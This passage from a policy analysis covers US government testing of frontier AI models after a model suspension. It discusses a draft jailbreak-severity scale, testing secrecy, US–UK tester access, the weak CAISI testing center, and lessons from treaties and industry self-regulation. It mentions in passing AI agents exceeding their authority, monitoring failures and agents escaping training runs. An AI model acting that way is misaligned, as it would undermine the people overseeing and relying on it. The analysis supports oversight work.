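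The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own post, Anthropic promises to give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. A government can thus obtain new commitments from a company in less than three weeks if it controls something the company badly needs.

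Such speed has a cost. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law, and it warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. This is probably exaggerated, but Anthropic has a point about the missing standard, because companies and governments have no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

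- how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific scores to argue about in June. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models, so a government would need testers who can check the scores independently.

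### The framework ordered in June

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an order creating a wider testing regime. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with the government. Operators of power grids or banks might then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar model.

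The government can get a model up to 30 days before the company's partners do, and the partners may get it well before the public. Suppose a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. The government could have access from 2 August, 60 days before the public. If the company instead released the model to everyone on 1 September, the government would get at most 30 days. The company could also offer less time, such as a week.

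Industry lobbying probably shaped this window. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

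A more serious limitation is that only cyber capabilities make a model "covered". A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify. CAISI's own agreements include biological and chemical risks, so the government could still examine such a model, but without the 30-day window or the NSA's involvement.

The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement for new models. It also leaves federal agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny by national security officials.

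Later events support this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". OpenAI may have wanted the review anyway, but it may also have been influenced by having just seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days.

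The agencies finished the framework almost exactly on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed its completion and a meeting with industry the next day. The framework took two months, compared with five years for the Council of Europe convention, but the convention's text is public. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, notes that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a date on which companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News returned to the subject in September.

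### What the secrecy protects

Some of this secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the results unreliable. A detailed report on how testers got past a safeguard would help attackers until the company fixed the flaw, and sometimes afterwards. A report on what a model can do against a particular kind of power station would also reveal how well that kind of station is defended. Companies also have trade secrets, and they would give testers less access if they expected details of their unreleased models to become public.

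None of these reasons applies very well to the framework itself. A government could publish the rules of the process, the kinds of danger it tests for, and what it expects a company to do after a bad result, while keeping the test questions and detailed findings secret. But CBS News found that neither the companies nor the administration has to release the results or even disclose who took part.

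Outsiders therefore can't check several things they would need to know in order to rely on the framework:

- whether a particular model went through testing, and for how long
- whether it met the government's standard
- whether the company fixed what the testers found
- whether the government treats every company alike

The last of these is especially important after the Fable 5 episode. If officials suspended one company's model and let a rival release a similar one, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was a good technical one or a political one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has urged the White House to publish the framework, and Tim Harper, who works on election security there, argues that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Publication would also help developers judge whether their next model was likely to be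 suspended a few days after launch.

Secrecy also makes good test results less useful to the public. If CAISI found a model safe, hospitals and foreign governments might reasonably trust it more, but they can't rely on a result they never see. By contrast, the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI testing can't be that open, because published results could help someone misuse a model, but much more could be published than is now.

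### The dispute over British access

UK AISI depends just as heavily on goodwill. Leading companies let it test their models before release, but no law requires them to. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models.

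Anthropic seems to have complied. It made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to some US organizations and said it was working with the US government to expand access. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged that his staff didn't have the model.

The American official said that testing in the United States first had been the policy for every new frontier model. That may be true, but UK AISI took part in the attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June, so any earlier version of the policy allowed British testing too.

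The United States has a reasonable case for testing first, because it has many systems to protect and every additional group with access to a dangerous model is another place it could leak from. But if American testers use their full 30 days and British testers then want the same, a company must have its model ready two months, rather than one, before it goes to partners. Companies in a close race would be tempted to let the British test after release, or not at all.

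A second team is also valuable because it may notice what the first has missed. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute would find a given serious flaw 60 percent of the time. If their results were independent, both would miss it 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Leaving out the British institute would raise that to 40 percent. Real teams use similar methods and would often miss the same flaws, so the actual increase would be smaller. But the British institute, which lost access, has about eight times the budget of the one that kept it, which could make the loss larger.

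The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give the British early access. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. If the report is accurate, the restriction lasted only a few weeks, but that isn't very reassuring, because UK AISI lost access at the request of one American office and regained it when the administration changed its mind. A treaty giving allied testers a right of access wouldn't have made such a request impossible, but Washington would have had to break or renegotiate a formal obligation, and the other parties could have objected.

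### CAISSI's money, leadership and independence

The American center, CAISI, has $10 million a year to examine models from companies that spend many billions. It had completed 40-odd assessments by May 2026. If all of them followed the agreements of August 2024, it did about two a month, so some must have been fairly quick.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares to become director. The White House forced him out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

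An AI testing center needs people who understand frontier models, and most such people have worked for a company that builds them. Some concern about conflicts of interest is fair, because former employees may be too kind to their old employer or too hard on its rivals. The usual remedy is for them to give up their shares in the old employer. If that isn't enough, the center will have trouble recruiting anyone with the right experience, particularly from a company that the administration dislikes.

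In June, administration officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House had already told it to remove its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The center continued testing internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November, three months after the agencies completed the framework, the center still wasn't publishing any.

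Some of this was a struggle over who should test AI. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in charge and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, which the May draft hadn't mentioned. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Security agencies know more about cyberattacks than a civilian standards office and can use classified information, but they are much less likely to share what they find with the public or other researchers.

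OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked for it to have more money and responsibility. A stronger CAISI could benefit OpenAI, which already had a relationship with it, and analysts thought that national security officials might slow releases down. A favourable review from a respected civilian tester would also help OpenAI if one of its models later caused harm. Trump's adviser David Sacks worried that an overzealous process would delay new models, whoever ran it.

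The center has since moved closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three of the center's senior officials would work there under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about this.

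Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration increasingly treats model safety as a matter of national security, which justifies secrecy and pushes aside privacy and civil rights. Others think being close to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

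These views are compatible. In an emergency, a tester who can reach the president's advisers within an hour is more useful than one who has to go through a department, and the Fable 5 directive suggests that the testers were not close enough to that decision. But an informal reporting line lets the advisers influence the testers without leaving a public record. If CAISSI found a serious danger in a model the White House was promoting as proof of American leadership, a formal rule could require the center to report it to Congress or other agencies. Under an informal arrangement, the advisers could receive the finding and decide that nobody else needed to see it.

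The purpose of government testing has also become less clear. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order, which invited government scrutiny before release, with the lighter approach of the September Accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role government testers have left if the largest companies are also supposed to hire their own evaluators. Government testers probably have two advantages that private evaluators can't match. They can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons and vulnerable systems, and they work for a government that can force a company to act.

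That second advantage could make companies more guarded. A company that shares a weakness with CAISI is sharing it with the Commerce Department, which may suspend the model. Anthropic responded to its suspension by promising to share more, but it was trying to get its models back at the time. Another company might offer only what the agreement clearly requires, or wait until it had fixed a problem before mentioning it. Public rules on what the government may do with a disclosure would reduce this risk, and they would have to bind the White House as well as the testers.

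As of May 2026, the center had no permanent basis in law, and several draft bills to give it one had failed to pass. That made it easy for one administration to create it and for the next to rename it, change its priorities and add new companies within months. A president could also close it without asking Congress, which would leave nobody to carry out the testing agreements.

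## How well have treaties and industry self-policing worked in other fields?

Agreements on frontier AI are only a few years old, so people who argue about them rely on evidence from older fields. Advocates of a treaty can cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries gave up nearly all ozone-destroying chemicals, while sceptics can cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on an enormous scale. Industry self-policing has a good reputation in nuclear power and a poor one in chemicals. Because famous cases can support almost any conclusion, the average result across many cases is a better place to start.

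### The average treaty

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records for studies measuring the effects of treaties (*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, 2022). They found 224 and combined the results of the 82 best in a meta-analysis. These covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with Hoffman in Nautilus (*Do international treaties work?*).

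The studies measured very different things, such as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted every result to a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A Z above about 2 means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If one treaty raises trade by 2 percent with a standard error of 0.5, and another cuts pollution by 20 percent with a standard error of 15, the first scores 4 and the second 1.3, although the second effect may be much bigger. Trade statistics are plentiful and precise, so this scale probably favours trade treaties a little.

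Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was associated with a fall in child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with a rise. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing little will happen if they ignore them.

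Trade treaties have an advantage that other treaties lack. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange concessions, so a country that raises its tariffs can lose access to another member's market. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. In disarmament, every state has an interest in whether the others comply, so these treaties often rely on inspectors. A treaty on frontier AI models would mostly resemble a disarmament treaty.

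The team also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. This is a discouraging sign for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on periodic reports and meetings. The finding is unlikely to have come from searching the data for something interesting, because the team had already planned comparisons by policy area and by enforcement in its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*.

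Treaties from economic organizations such as the WTO also did better than those from UN agencies, and there were signs that larger negotiating groups produced weaker treaties. Poirier and Hoffman think consensus may be the reason, since the text has to accommodate each additional government's objections.

Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may not have studied many treaties rigorously enough to find a benefit. A treaty against a rare catastrophe is especially hard to evaluate statistically. If one had prevented a nuclear war, the data would show only that no war took place. The enforcement finding is a correlation, and governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The study also left out agreements between only two countries, so it offers little evidence about a deal between the United States and China, such as one modelled on the 1972 Incidents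 at Sea Agreement.

### Easy promises

States comply with most of their treaties, yet the results have been weak. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that this is because states mostly agree to things that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who finds that local orchestras make few mistakes even after the district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may just have switched to easier pieces.

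To allow for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, was shallow by this standard. It let their nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 percent, so neither side needed much encouragement to comply.

Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting. Let c be what a government gains in each period when everyone complies, g the extra gain from cheating once, and T the number of periods for which the others retaliate by suspending the treaty. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

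g ≤ c × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where δ is how much a government values the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.95, two periods of retaliation deter any cheating worth up to 1.85 times c, and permanent retaliation deters cheating worth up to 19 times c. Downs and colleagues use the same δ for two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

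The formula assumes that retaliation can still hurt the cheater after the cheating is over. If a government believed that a secret AI project would give it a lasting military lead, g would be very large, and the other parties might no longer be able to retaliate.

Downs and colleagues were criticizing a more optimistic group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) recounts that realist approaches had pushed research on compliance to the margins since the Second World War. The optimists replied to the realists that most violations aren't deliberate. States break treaties because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the means to comply, or because circumstances change. On this view, threats don't fix these problems, and retaliation can destroy working cooperation. The Chayeses think technical help and transparency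 do more. They add that the risk of discovery can deter cheating even without a penalty, because some violations benefit a state only while they are secret, and that a treaty needs only enough compliance to serve its purpose.

Downs and colleagues respond with the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Japan broke it systematically and often secretly, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Ambiguous wording in the treaty doesn't explain these violations. Downs and colleagues also note that governments made retaliation almost automatic when they agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, whereas they had used sanctions only once under the old GATT.

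The Chayeses are more convincing about agreements that each party wants to keep anyway, such as a promise to warn others of an accident. A limit on training runs would be more like the naval treaty. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument fails if governments are seldom strongly tempted to cheat, but few AI companies or governments would say they are only weakly tempted to build a better model.

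Selection may also explain why the meta-analysis found much smaller effects for ratification than for signature, and none for entry into force, as Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He thinks negotiating and signing a treaty changes how governments behave. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty did not cause that decision.

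### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans when scientists discovered that they destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British researchers reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which originally required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They soon agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The parties have now eliminated about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

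The Montreal Protocol probably succeeded mainly because CFCs had substitutes. Users were willing to switch, and the large chemical companies that made CFCs could sell the replacements. The treaty also barred its members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out costly. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Every UN member eventually joined.

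Downs and colleagues doubt that the treaty changed much. They cite economists who found that it codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and note that most of the reductions came before ratification. This is a fair criticism of the original text, but it is less persuasive about the later phase-out, which reached many countries whose companies had made no voluntary commitments.

Violations were also unusually easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from stations in Asia to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without having to inspect any factories. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

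As with CFCs, a few companies dominate the production of frontier AI. But refrigerator buyers wanted cold food, which another chemical could provide, whereas buyers of frontier models want the same capabilities that make the models dangerous. Narrower systems could replace general ones for some purposes, though probably not for most of what customers now pay for. Secret CFC production can also be detected from traces in the atmosphere, a method that wouldn't work for a secret training run.

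The Montreal Protocol's revision procedure is the part that would transfer best to an AI treaty. The parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds all of them without another round of ratification. MIRI's draft AI treaty has a similar procedure, but its parties would have to use it much more often because AI keeps changing in a way that CFC chemistry did not.

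### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s; nine countries have them today.

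The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason nuclear weapons haven't spread further. Many members never wanted them, and others felt safe under American protection. American pressure did much to stop South Korea and Taiwan when they tried to develop them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Still, the treaty's inspections gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were also forgoing these weapons, which must have made it easier to refrain.

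Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the sites it had declared. They discovered the extent of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency responded with a protocol that gives inspectors much wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found that their samples didn't match the government's account of how much plutonium it had produced. Other governments spent the next decade alternating between deals and threats, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Downs and colleagues recall an old article by the strategist Fred Iklé, "After Detection—What?", whose title describes the problem of how to respond once inspectors find a violation.

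Advanced chips are a little like enriched uranium, because few factories can make them and inspectors can count them. But anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them as often as they like, which is impossible with plutonium. Nuclear inspectors aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, since turning it into a weapon takes time. But a state with a large stock of chips could break the training limit in MIRI's draft within hours.

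The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest powers keep their nuclear weapons and mainly restricted everyone else, whereas an effective AI treaty would have to restrict the United States and China first. Governments had also already seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

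The Soviet government was one of the three official depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it was greatly expanding its biological weapons program at about the time the treaty came into force. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the program, many in an organization called Biopreparat that supposedly did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. The West learned how large the program was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

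Lack of verification is the obvious explanation, but inspection would have been difficult anyway. A laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment, and a small sample of bacteria is enough to restart production. The United States had already given up its program in 1969, partly because it thought biological weapons had little military value, so the convention required very little of it. The Soviet Union thought the weapons were more useful and faced no real risk of punishment.

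Frontier AI is hard to police for some of the same reasons as biological weapons. The same model can help a vaccine researcher or a weapons designer, a new training method takes up hardly any space, and outsiders can't easily judge a project's purpose. Large training runs are easier to detect in one respect, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, which growing pathogens doesn't. But governments expect AI to be extremely valuable to their armies and economies, so a treaty banning it would need much better verification than one banning something that half of them had already given up.

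Pasechnik's defection also supports the case for whistleblower protection, which MIRI's draft partly relies on, but he came forward about 15 years after the program began to expand. Fixing the convention now would be hard. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, which calls for governments to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, argues that the existing treaties already provide a legal basis but that consensus on new obligations is likely to be difficult in today's political climate.

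### The Convention on Early Notification

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms with contamination from outside the plant, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. On 26 September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later.

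The convention requires a country whose accident may spread dangerous radiation to another to notify the countries at risk immediately, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to give them information that helps them limit the harm. It doesn't restrict what anyone may build. Countries don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they can do so voluntarily.

This convention is the best available evidence that treaties can be made quickly. Diplomats moved fast because they had just seen the consequences of silence and because the convention required so little. It is very shallow by the standards of Downs and colleagues, but it may still be worth having because an early warning gives governments time to keep people indoors and test food.

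Even a promise as easy to keep as reporting a nuclear accident can fail. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium in the air. Most of the evidence pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied any accident there. The concentrations over Europe were harmless, so the convention may not have required a report, and it leaves that judgment first to the country concerned.

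Radiation from Chernobyl set off an alarm in Sweden, but the victims of AI agents that break into computers abroad may not notice them, or may blame an ordinary criminal. The Soviet authorities owned the Chernobyl reactor, so they didn't need a law requiring a company to report the accident to them. With AI, the company running the agents will usually learn of the problem before its government does. A notification treaty for AI would therefore work only if companies had to tell their own governments quickly.

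### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. The program has ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from pollution prevention to emergency planning.

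The codes required companies to have programs but didn't specify what those programs had to achieve. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by redesigning its factory or by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for poor performance during the initiative's first decade.

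In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. About 130 companies were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and counted a facility as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than predicted.

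Companies that joined were already dirtier than average, and they then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years, but after 1990 improvement sped up mainly among non-members.

King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the program did harm. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. That kind of test can estimate the program's effect only from companies that joined or left during those years, and few did. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly. The fairest reading is that the study found no benefit from the program.

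Later work was less favorable to self-regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. All plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so members were in effect several years behind.

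A program meant to reduce pollution could increase it if membership relieved companies of outside pressure. King and Lenox say such a program may act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies free riding as another problem, since any company can benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing its share of the work.

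The program's record on accidents seems to be better. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, is more favourable to the program and covers accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Companies may have been willing to learn from each other about accidents because an explosion hurts the company that owns the plant, whereas pollution mostly hurts the neighbours.

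The association required independent certification from 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared members with similar non-members at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Checking that a company has the required procedures may also reveal little about whether anyone follows them. The auditors in the White House Accord could have the same problem.

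Self-policing should be easier in frontier AI than it was under Responsible Care, because there are far fewer companies and they can watch each other more closely. But King and Lenox could do their study only because American law requires factories to publish their toxic emissions, and they note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies publish no comparable data on how often their agents exceed their authority or their monitoring fails, so a voluntary AI program could do as badly as Responsible Care and no one could prove it. Ten years of data would also be less useful for AI, because frontier companies replace their models within months, while chemical plants change slowly.

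### The nuclear operators' institute

Soon after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends teams of experienced people into every plant and measures its performance against standards that the industry helped write. According to a description in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, INPO has 27 members, which gave it ample authority to press individual companies to change.

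The operators had a strong reason to care about each other's mistakes, because American law makes all of them contribute to the damages if an accident at any one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. The blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is not a neutral source, but if he is right about the insurers, operators have little choice about joining, even though membership is officially voluntary.

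The regulator's power also mattered, because a company that ignored INPO still had to face the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 1991 that the NRC had access to INPO's evaluations but showed no sign of using them in place of its own inspections. However, the NRC sometimes didn't issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

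King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. However, there is no comparison group, because every American operator belongs to INPO. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Peer inspectors can also miss things. INPO and the NRC both failed to notice corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining.

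The arrangement has lasted, and the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a section that INPO prepared. Other industries have tried to copy it. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the White House's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. The Oil & Gas Journal urged the industry to take the idea seriously. *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the commission's final report, called for better government oversight but described the industry's commitment to changing its own safety culture as most crucial. In 2011 the oil companies created a safety center, but they put it inside the trade association that lobbies for them.

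Frontier AI companies are few enough for an institute like INPO, and they share a reputation, as the reactor operators did, but they lack most of the other conditions that INPO had. A power company in Ohio didn't lose customers to one in Georgia when it shared a safety lesson, while AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. No law makes Anthropic pay for damage that OpenAI's agents cause. AI companies also don't need a licence that a regulator could revoke. Reactor operators had decades to learn how a few standard designs behave, and INPO's inspectors had run such plants themselves. An AI inspector may face a type of model that nobody has operated before.

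### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

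The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, set up a program for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so the space agency NASA took over the program in 1976. NASA removes the names from each report, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

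The separation between NASA and the regulator is probably the most important feature. It lets people report a problem without giving evidence to the agency that could punish them, while the regulator can still punish violations it discovers in other ways. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA can't use the number of reports to estimate how often a problem occurs. It also can't order airlines to fix anything. Flying became much safer over the following decades, but better aircraft, training and accident investigations also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from confidential reports.

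A similar reporting system could help with AI, but anonymity would be much harder to provide. Hundreds of thousands of pilots, controllers and mechanics can file reports, so a report of an altitude error could have come from many people. A report that agents had escaped from a particular kind of training run might narrow the source to one of three companies and perhaps twenty employees.

Pilots also have a personal interest in safety that AI developers mostly don't share, because an accident could kill them. An aviation warning about terrain stays useful for years, whereas a warning about one model's behaviour may be out of date by the time another company reads it. Flaws in monitoring or test environments probably last longer.

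### Conditions for success

The cases differ from frontier AI in different places.

| Case | Main actors | Can outsiders see a violation? | Substitutes | Pace of change | Disaster first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | A few large producers, all states | Yes, in the atmosphere | Good | Slow | No, but an ozone hole |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A few dozen capable states | Often, with inspectors | Allies' protection | Slow | Yes |
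| Biological Weapons Convention | Any state with good laboratories | Rarely | Other weapons | Slow, now faster | No |
| Early Notification | About 30 states with reactors | Yes, once radiation spreads | Not needed | Slow | Yes |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies | Partly, from public data | Varied | Slow | Yes |
| INPO | A few dozen operators | Yes, with inspectors | Not needed | Slow | Yes |
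| Aviation reporting | Hundreds of thousands of people | Rarely, for near misses | Not needed | Slow | Yes |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries | Rarely | Few | Months | Not yet |

Treaties have worked when they were easy for governments to keep. The Early Notification convention was easy to keep from the start, and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made the Montreal Protocol easy to keep too. If a treaty requires governments to give up something they badly want, someone must be able to detect violations and the other parties must be willing to respond. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked a way to detect violations, and parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have sometimes been unwilling to respond to them. An AI incident-reporting treaty could come close to being easy to keep, but a cap on AI training would need both detection and a willingness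 to respond.

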